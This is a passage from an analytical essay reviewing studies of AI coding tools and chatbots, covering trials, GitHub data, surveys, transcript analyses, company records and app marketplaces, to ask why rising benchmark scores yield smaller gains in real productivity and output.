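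Failed attempts that never become pull requests are also missing. Suppose a developer asks for ten changes and submits only those the model completes, all of which are merged. If the older model completes eight and a better one completes all ten, the merge rate is 100% in both cases, even though the developer finishes 25% more work with the better model. Only the weekly counts could reveal such a gain, and their interval rules out a 25% gain from an average upgrade but not a 10% gain.

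### Whether people delegate only what older models can do

Hua's main explanation is that developers give agents work that the older model could already do. This would explain why nearly all pull requests were merged even before the upgrades and why a better model made so little difference.

As support, Hua cites an Anthropic survey in which its engineers and researchers said they mostly gave Claude low-stakes tasks that were easy to check. The pull requests also showed no sign that developers took on harder tasks after an upgrade. Developers who switched and those who did not wrote descriptions of about the same length, mentioned about as many files and proposed new features about as often. These are crude measures of difficulty, since a hard bug can have a short description, and one week may be too soon for people to discover what a new model can do.

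The study never measured whether the older model could do the delegated tasks, and high merge rates are weak evidence that it could. Code that a developer repaired by hand before submitting is counted as merged, just like code the agent got right on the first try. As a second explanation, Hua suggests that the benchmarks do not represent real work well. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, does not test whether a model can work out a vague request or revise its code after a review.

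Both explanations predict a flat merge rate, but only the second implies a trend gap. Researchers could distinguish between them by collecting real requests from developers and running the older model several times on each one. If Hua's main explanation is right, the older model should succeed on nearly all the requests. A high failure rate would be strong evidence against that explanation.

A randomised trial could go further. Developers would first list the tasks they would normally do themselves and those they would give to an agent. Researchers would then randomly assign the older or newer model to each task and measure the time taken and the quality of the result. If the delegation account is right, the newer model should help much more with the tasks developers usually do themselves. If it helps little with either kind, the benchmark gain has not carried over to their work, or something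 else is holding the developers back.

### Thirteen models on the same tasks

When researchers assign the tasks, people can't choose to delegate only the easy ones. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a randomised trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each participant worked either without AI or with one of 13 models, released over several years, on tasks such as revising a report or analysing an experiment. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional rated it at least 5 out of 7.

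Each year of model progress cut completion time by about 8%. The standard error implies an interval from roughly −15% to just below zero. This result is compatible with the GitHub result, although Hua presents the two as different. New versions of Opus arrived about two months apart, and at 8% a year, two months of progress would reduce completion time by only 1.4%. An effect of that size is well within Hua's interval for weekly merged pull requests.

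The 8% figure is also less certain than it looks, because Merali's calculation treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. The figure therefore combines the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer model. When Merali looked only at people who had AI, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their model was associated with a 6% reduction in completion time, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

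The effect was larger on analytical tasks, at 10.7% a year, than on tasks that required several steps with other software, where it was 4.8% and not statistically significant. But participants used a plain chat window, and the models could not operate the other software themselves. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the agents of 2026.

The quality results are more relevant to the gap. Merali also had graders mark the models' unaided work on the analytical tasks. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the average grade by 0.51 points, and the best models scored at least 5 out of 7. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whether the model was strong or weak, compared with 3.5 for people without AI, because they improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse.

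This experiment found a gap between model scores and assisted work on the same tasks, with the same grading. Delegating easy tasks can't explain the gap, because the stronger models produced better answers to the tasks people were working on. The loss happened when people used those answers. Merali suggests that people bring work back towards their own standard, though the pay scheme may have contributed, since nobody earned more for a 7 than for a 5. If the same thing happens at work, model scores could rise faster than output even if they measure the models perfectly.

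The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, in which a tenfold increase in model compute made people 12.3% faster and raised the grades of their work by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. Translators may be better at recognising when a draft needs no changes, or translation may offer fewer ways to make a draft worse.

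### Copilot's upgrade in 2022

An older natural experiment seems to contradict Hua more directly. When GitHub launched Copilot in October 2021, it supported Python but not R, although the model could handle both. In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024) matched 1,187 Python packages with as many R packages and found that contributions to the Python packages rose by 37% relative to the R packages.

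GitHub gave Copilot a better model in June 2022, and contributions rose again. Maintenance changes, such as bug fixes, increased by 0.95 per package each quarter, on top of the 1.73 increase that followed the launch. Changes that developed new functionality rose by 0.29, which was not statistically significant. When contributions were instead classified by whether they added a new function to the code, both kinds increased, but routine work still increased more.

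However, Copilot's preview period ended at about the same time as the upgrade, and Yeverechyahu and colleagues think the effect grew as more people adopted the tool. New users could have produced much of the second rise even if the model had stayed the same. The study also tracks packages, so it can't show whether existing contributors did more or more people joined. The number of new package versions rose by only about 10%, much less than the number of contributions.

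### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Two studies of an earlier government order, Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in April 2023, differ even on the direction of the effect. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. It found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, so ChatGPT may have been reducing their output. But users in Italy closed fewer issues.

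*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the least experienced quarter of users and did not change significantly among the rest.

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the shorter study's narrow window, but their own weekly figures don't support this well. They found an 8% fall in the first week of the ban, which covers the same four working days as the shorter study. Differences in measurement are a more likely cause. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether each person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did. The studies also used different control countries and different cutoffs between novices and experienced users.

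The apparent effect of the ban had already depended on the choice of outcome in the first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They emphasised a 50% drop in the likelihood that a developer would release software in the first two working days of the ban, but the total number of recorded events in the same sample showed no systematic change.

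Both studies compare having ChatGPT with not having it, so they can't show what a better model adds. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Copilot remained available and Italian searches for ways around the ban jumped. The results still give a sense of scale. If losing ChatGPT lowered output by 6.4%, getting it back would raise output by 6.8%. Hua's interval for weekly merged pull requests extends to 10.2%, so an average upgrade in 2026 could have added as much as ChatGPT did in 2023 without the study detecting it.

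## Surveys, transcripts and the difference between speed and value

Productivity trials measure how long tasks take, and studies of GitHub count pull requests, but neither measures how much the finished work is worth. This problem is worst for surveys and transcript studies, because they look at the tasks people choose once they have AI, and those choices shift towards work that AI has made quicker (task substitution). Estimates from these surveys and studies range from a time saving of 4% to a speedup of 13 times, partly because they measure different things.

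### Three measures of the same gain

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a METR note, model how people choose their tasks. A person has a fixed number of hours and divides them among tasks to get the most value. AI cuts the time that some tasks take, and the person then chooses a new mix. The gain from AI can be measured in three ways:

gain on old tasks = hours the old mix takes without AI / hours it takes with AI

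value gain = value of the new mix / value of the old mix

gain on new tasks = hours the new mix would take without AI / hours it takes with AI

An accompanying METR note gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

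With AI, the old mix would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 8/6, or 1.33. The new mix takes eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, a gain of 12/8, or 1.5. The value gain depends on how the engineer values the two kinds of work. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, a gain of 5.66/4, or 1.41.

The value gain falls between the other two for a general reason. The old mix now takes six hours, so the engineer could do 1.33 times as much of everything in a full day. If that is worth 1.33 times as much, value must rise by at least 1.33 times, because the engineer would switch to a different mix only if it were worth more.

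Value can have risen by a factor of at most 1.5. The new mix would previously have taken 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in an eight-hour day. The engineer preferred the old mix, so it must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one.

The three measures differ more as AI saves more time. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the same engineer's gain is a factor of 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. All three figures are correct, but the largest is nearly twice the smallest.

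The argument assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. It also assumes that people know how much time AI saves them and plan their work accordingly, which the developers in METR's early-2025 study did not do. METR adds that people may use AI partly to learn skills for later. Misjudging the time saved or using AI to learn can reverse the order of the measures.

### Cadillac tasks

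The gain on new tasks is most misleading when people start doing things they would never have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". The name comes from a comparison in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) between AI and an invention that makes a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota without making other cars cheaper. Someone who then buys a Cadillac gains less than the full difference in price, because they were unwilling to pay it before.

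A researcher who helped develop the formal model began making personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app might have taken months to write by hand, but the researcher had written almost no such apps before, so they were probably not worth months of work.

A small amount of work that AI greatly speeds up can dominate an estimate of time saved. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website with AI, 30 times as fast as by hand. In a 40-hour week, that is four hours on the website and 36 on everything else. Without AI, the same work would take 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours, so the academic appears to work 3.9 times as fast.

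The academic's choices give only a wide range for the website's value. Not building it before suggests it was worth less than 120 hours of other work, and building it now suggests it is worth at least four hours. The value of the academic's week could therefore be anywhere from unchanged to almost 3.9 times what it was before.

### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) used Claude to analyse 100,000 conversations on Anthropic's website. For each one, Claude estimated how long the task would take a competent professional without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut completion time by about 80%. Claude estimated, for instance, that some users developed curriculum materials in 11 minutes that would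 otherwise have taken 4.5 hours.

To check the estimates of how long tasks take without AI, the researchers gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The rank correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude tended to overestimate, especially on short tasks. The check covered only software tasks and did not test the estimates of time spent with AI.

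Estimates of how long tasks take with Claude are probably too low, because a transcript doesn't show what users do after the conversation. An 80% reduction leaves 17 minutes of an 84-minute task. If the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the result, the reduction falls to 44%. Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, so the savings don't represent the rest of their work.

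Experiments generally find smaller gains. A review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts most productivity gains at 20% to 60% in controlled studies and 15% to 30% in real workplaces. If these are gains in output per hour, the workplace tasks take 13% to 23% less time.

### From time saved to economic output

Tamkin and McCrory went on to estimate what their time savings would mean for the US economy. They used Hulten's theorem, which weights the improvement in each task by the task's share of the economy. METR simplifies the calculation to two numbers. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and do them five times as fast, which gives

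0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

METR reports this as a gain of roughly 17%, but 0.177 is a change in the logarithm of output, which is equivalent to a 19% increase. Spread over ten years, that is Tamkin and McCrory's estimate of 1.8% a year, about the rate at which total US labour productivity has grown since 2019.

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small improvements, but a fivefold speedup is large. Applying the theorem anyway means assuming that people keep spending the same share of their time on the tasks AI speeds up. Cunningham shows how much this assumption matters when AI makes a tenth of someone's work five times as fast. The result also depends on whether researchers measure that tenth before or after people start using AI.

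| How easily the faster tasks replace other work | Output gain if the 10% share is from before AI | Output gain if the 10% share is from after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| Slightly | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| Enough to keep time shares constant | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Easily | 40.0% | 8.7% |

If the tasks that AI speeds up can easily replace other work, people move time into them. If those tasks took 10% of work time before AI, the gain is large because their share will grow, but if they take 10% after AI, the gain is small because people must have spent very little time on them before.

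Tamkin and McCrory took their shares from standard job descriptions, which mostly reflect work before AI. On Cunningham's figures, that should make the estimate too low if the tasks are good substitutes for other work. METR still thinks it is probably too high, because the job descriptions group many different tasks together. Claude may be five times as fast at translating a paragraph pasted into a chat, but it doesn't necessarily speed up all of a translator's work by that much. People may be doing more of the translations that suit Claude.

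Suppose AI speeds up only a fifth of the hours people used to spend on each group of tasks, and the mix within the group doesn't change. The group then takes 16% less time instead of 80% less, and the formula gives

0.11 × ln(1 / 0.84) ≈ 0.019

That is a gain of about 2%, even though every conversation Claude examined could still show an 80% saving.

The estimate also assumes that everyone who does these tasks will use AI within ten years, and that AI won't improve during that time. The second assumption lowers the estimate. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a company blog post, reports that Anthropic has since lowered the annual figure from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points to allow for tasks on which Claude fails.

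### Coding transcripts at METR

METR applied a similar method to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand. The estimates excluded failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

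METR measured the time with AI by counting every ten-minute period in which a person typed at least one message, and counted each period only once if they were running several agents. By this measure, the staff were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, so AI cut completion time by 33% to 92%. The count could be too high, because a single message adds ten minutes, or too low, because half an hour spent reading code without typing adds nothing.

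METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by staff. The two sets usually agreed within a factor of two or three, but GPT-5's estimates were higher in most cases. Staff members' estimates of their own speedup were also lower than the figures derived from the transcripts. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it couldn't detect when a later session undid the work.

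Substitution probably inflated the results as well. METR examined eight pull requests by one person, who would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight without AI. If that work had no value, a tenfold speedup would fall to 5.3 times. In an internal Anthropic survey, staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work.

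The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. METR's example is a researcher who codes four times as fast with AI for four hours and spends another four in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall speedup is 2.5, not 4.

For these reasons, METR treats the results as a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain. The limit is soft because staff might save more time on work the transcripts don't cover, such as research in a chat window, though METR considers that unlikely for this group.

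The person with the highest speedup usually had more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents. METR notes that its developer trial, in which people worked on one issue at a time, may have missed gains from running agents in parallel. But people may give the extra agents less valuable tasks.

### Engineer effort in the Codex repository

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to estimate how much work engineers finish in a day. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models read each merged pull request and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to write it without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and divided those hours among the days the contributor had worked on the change.

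| Quarter | Days with contributions | Days with at least 12 hours of unaided work | Days with at least 24 hours of unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By mid-2026, on one day in twelve, contributors finished more work than any engineer could have written by hand in a day, up from about one day in a hundred in late 2025. These shares are uncertain because the highest of the three estimates was typically 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch had no recorded times to compare them with. A contributor who wrote code over several days but saved it all on one would also appear impossibly productive that day.

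The trend is more reliable than the levels because the same models assessed every quarter. If the models overestimated all pull requests by the same factor, too many days would exceed 24 hours of estimated work, but that alone wouldn't make the share of such days rise over time. But changes in what people build could. Epoch regards the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or choose simpler designs. If contributors added more nonessential features as agents improved, estimated effort would grow faster than the value of their work.

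Pricing the work doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Anthropic compared tasks in Claude Code with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% in seven months. But a freelancer's price partly reflects how long the job takes, so an app that would take weeks to build by hand looks valuable even if its user would never have paid for it.

### Asking people about value

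Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly software engineers, researchers, academics and PhD students. It asked how much AI increased the speed and, separately, the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, equivalent to a 67% reduction in completion time. The medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Respondents had to imagine how they would have worked without AI. METR first asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It then asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Finally, it asked what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. METR had expected the first and third questions to give equivalent answers, but they differed noticeably, so the 1.4 and the 2 partly reflect the wording.

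The sample may not represent technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who replied at a much higher rate, reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew that developers in METR's first trial had misjudged their speed, or they may have overcorrected.

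METR also checked the seven people who had given at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted agents had. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased quantity more than value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. Extreme answers have little effect on a median, but these suggest that the question is hard to answer accurately.

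Cunningham and Whitfill's model predicts the difference between speed and value if people answered the speed question with their current tasks in mind. The table shows three ways to get a threefold gain on new tasks, assuming people keep dividing their time as they did before AI.

| Share of time on tasks AI speeds up | Speedup on those tasks | Gain on old tasks | Value gain | Gain on new tasks |
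|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 20% | 11 times | 1.22 | 1.62 | 3 |
| 10% | 21 times | 1.11 | 1.36 | 3 |

The value gains reported in the survey make sense if AI greatly speeds up between a tenth and somewhat less than half of people's work. This shows only that the answers are consistent with each other, since people could be overestimating both speed and value. METR had expected an even larger difference between the speed and value gains.

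Respondents put their value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and at a median of 2 times in March 2026, an increase of 54% in a year. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027. By comparison, time horizons would more than triple in a year even at the older pace of doubling every seven months. But the 2025 estimate relies on memory, and METR measured a slowdown in a trial from that period, although in a different group of people.

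### When saved time does not become output

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 about both time and output. Those who had used AI for work in the previous week said it had reduced their working time by 3.8% on average, and about half reported almost no change. This figure is much lower than Anthropic's 80% partly because it covers all their working hours, including the many in which they didn't use AI.

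The survey also asked workers how much they produced compared with an earlier level of 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, or practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job. If so, AI benefits workers, and a model that includes the value of leisure would capture that benefit, but employers would see no increase in output.

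The correlation alone is weak evidence for this. Someone who uses AI to produce more in the same hours reports higher output and no time saved, while someone who does the same work and finishes early reports time saved and no higher output. A mix of these workers could produce a correlation near zero even if AI made everyone more productive. Workers also had to estimate both changes from memory, and random errors in their estimates would hide a real relationship.

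### Several estimates for one company

Estimates of AI's effect at Anthropic depend heavily on the measure. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under the same assumption as in the square-root example, their total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

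This result barely changes with how easily code can replace other research work, but it depends heavily on the new code being as useful as the old. A rough estimate based on METR's first trial is that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. If that is right, output rises by only about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is 2.5 times, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

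In March 2026, Anthropic staff's median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that employees who considered the question carefully would say AI speeds up their labour by a factor closer to 1.5. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, wording and framing.

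Faster researchers also don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress depends on computing power too. Kwa cites a formula in which researchers working 2.83 times as fast would make overall progress 1.77 times as fast. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, but that estimate applies to well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

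### What substitution can explain

Better models could widen the difference between the time people save on individual tasks and the value they gain. Suppose AI makes a fifth of someone's work 11 times faster, and a newer model makes it 110 times faster. If the person keeps dividing their time in the same way, the gain on new tasks rises from 3 to 22.8, but the value gain rises only from 1.62 to 2.56. The value of the work would lag far behind the benchmark trend even if the benchmark didn't overstate how quickly the models had improved.

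However, substitution cannot explain every disappointing result. In Cunningham and Whitfill's model, AI never makes a task slower, so the model can't account for the slowdown in METR's first trial. Substitution also doesn't explain why maintainers reject code that passes its tests. It applies best to people who report huge savings on tasks they chose with AI in mind, but their reports would show much the same pattern if they overestimated how long those tasks would take without AI.

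Fixing the tasks in advance should help separate the two. METR's second trial did this, and its savings were far below the survey's 67%. But the developers listed their tasks knowing they might get to use AI, so METR thinks the tasks fell somewhere between the old mix and the new one. Selection also affected those results.

Cunningham suggests more direct tests. Researchers could ask people to list the tasks they would do with and without AI, or add an artificial delay, such as a few minutes of solving CAPTCHAs before each task. If substitution is the main explanation, even a short delay should make people drop many of the tasks on which AI seems to save them the most time.

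## What firms, software markets and payrolls record

AI can help people write useful code faster without much increasing the amount of finished software, if review, testing or decisions about what to build hold up the work. Unlike trials of single tasks, company and software-market records track work from the code to its users.

### How much faster coding can save

If coding takes a share *s* of the time needed to ship a product and becomes *k* times as fast, the total time falls by

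s × (1 − 1/k)

In the earlier example, coding takes 30% of the time, so making it five times as fast saves 24% of the total (0.3 × 0.8). The table's last column assumes that the team spends the saved time on its next product.

| Coding speed | Fall in total time | Rise in products shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 15% | 18% |
| 5 times | 24% | 32% |
| 10 times | 27% | 37% |
| Instant | 30% | 43% |

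The formula treats the time spent on other stages as fixed, but faster coding can increase it. If review used to take 20% of the total time and now takes 50% longer because there is more code to read, the 24% saving shrinks to 14%. The limit is stricter when different people do the reviewing. If a company's reviewers can handle 100 pull requests a week and already receive 100, faster coding won't increase what the company ships until they review faster or less carefully.

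### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

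AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a gain of about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. However, these methods don't count benefits that reached all developers at once as effects of AI, including the benefit of better models.

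The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. They worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
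|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer gave detailed attention to about as many pull requests as before. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The company reached its target partly by no longer requiring people to read all of the code.

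This did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones introduced by AI. The share of pull requests that merged also fell from 91% to 85%. The researchers call this change small, but it raised the unmerged share by two thirds, from 9% to 15%.

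When people did review AI-written code, it took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge than other code of similar size by the same author in the same month. It received slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. This suggests that the delay arose because reviewers were short of time rather than because authors had more to fix, although AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the data don't show.

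The gain was also larger in newer code. Adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, though the 12% increase could have been chance. Reviewers handled both kinds of code, so a shortage of reviewers doesn't easily explain the difference. Models may be less useful in old code, as METR's first trial suggested, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology.

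The company had unlimited AI budgets and strong management support, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what is typical. They also had no measure of what the extra code was worth to customers.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on public GitHub through to release, when a project is packaged for others to install. They combined GitHub's records with Microsoft's data on who used its tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, which avoided a control group full of people using AI privately.

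The researchers studied autocomplete in 2022 and two kinds of agent in 2025. Supervised agents edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
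| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

The paper's best-known figures, 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, are sums of the rows for commits and releases, respectively. No single group of developers went through all three stages. Autonomous agents also add to the first total but not the second, because they can't publish releases themselves. Comparing the same tool's effects on commits and releases is more informative. Supervised agents raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%.

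People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To gauge this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if Docker caused none of that increase, most of the effect of supervised agents on commits would remain.

To explain why the gains shrink, the researchers model software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces *G* times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

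[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and σ measures how easily extra material from the earlier stage can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25. A σ well below 1 means that adding only code or only human effort helps little.

With these values, ρ is −3. Autocomplete multiplies lines of code by 3.28, and applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, gives a predicted 9.1% increase in releases. Unlimited code would raise that prediction only to 9.5%, so in this model autocomplete had already produced nearly all the extra releases that writing code faster could bring.

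Supervised agents have gone past that limit, raising releases by 20%, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. The bottleneck in software may therefore move or ease as AI takes on more of the work, and a formula that fixes coding's share at 30% would then underestimate future savings.

Gains would also shrink if agents wrote a lot of useless code, or if developers needed several extra commits to correct an agent's mistakes, so shrinking gains don't prove that there is a human bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues point out that wordy code can't inflate the number of commits or releases, but repeated corrections could inflate commits. Release counts may also understate output, because a team that publishes monthly can put twice as many features into each release.

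### Whether newer models raised output

Early adopters of Claude Code increased their output most sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, a tool whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the increase came more from better models than from practice.

He and colleagues seem to disagree. At their company, AI users did not gain significantly more than non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5, and output rose with accumulated AI use. But by the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. The method also can't detect a benefit that reached everyone, and much of the company's growth came in early 2026 for all developers at once. Heavy AI use may be as much a result of high output as a cause of it.

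The two studies are therefore compatible with a large effect from better models. The finding that merge rates did not improve after model upgrades is also compatible with a large effect, since developers can merge the same share of more pull requests. If newer models are producing more usable code, the benchmark trend reflects at least some real progress, even if little of it reaches the final product.

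### New apps and their users

Software still needs users after it is released. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four software marketplaces and found an increase in three. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google Play had a long decline to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered modestly. New extensions for the Chrome browser began to increase in 2024, before coding agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

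People did not use more new software as a result. The researchers added up the downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google Play and continued to fall for Chrome. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they take this as evidence that the extra apps didn't even give people a better choice. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that finds a modest audience falls from 21% to 14%, the number that find one still rises by a third. Some people may have found an app that suits them better without using more apps in total.

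Usage may also be flat because the new apps are poor or because their makers have not had time to test and improve them. Even good apps compete for limited attention, and people can take more than three months to discover them. A coding benchmark would not capture any of this, because it measures whether a model can build what someone asks for, not whether anyone wants it. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where AI could be saving time.

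### Progress inside Google DeepMind

AI companies are a useful test because their staff have the newest models and know how to use them. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had seen no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

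People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That percentage alone doesn't show whether people are holding up work that the models could finish without them, or whether the models can't yet be trusted to finish it. Even if coding were fully automated, researchers would still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

The company's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a few weeks later. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports a Financial Times interview, published on 29 November, in which he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent quality gains and a faster release schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

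A company can publish several versions of similar strength, so four releases in five weeks do not show that ability is growing faster. AI could have helped Google DeepMind prepare models for release without changing the slope of its index. The newest model came out after the October report, so progress may have sped up since. But until Google DeepMind publishes a newer index, the steady trend measured in that report is better evidence than the opinion about causes given in the interview.

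Checking may become a bottleneck in other research too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on discussions with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says that validating AI-generated ideas is a growing problem for science. An agent that proposes a hundred hypotheses an hour won't produce discoveries at that rate if each one takes a month to test in the laboratory.

### Danish payrolls

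Denmark has unusually good records for checking whether AI has affected people's pay or hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links monthly payroll records up to December 2024 to surveys of workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software development, accounting and journalism. The surveys ran in late 2023 and late 2024, and the second covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

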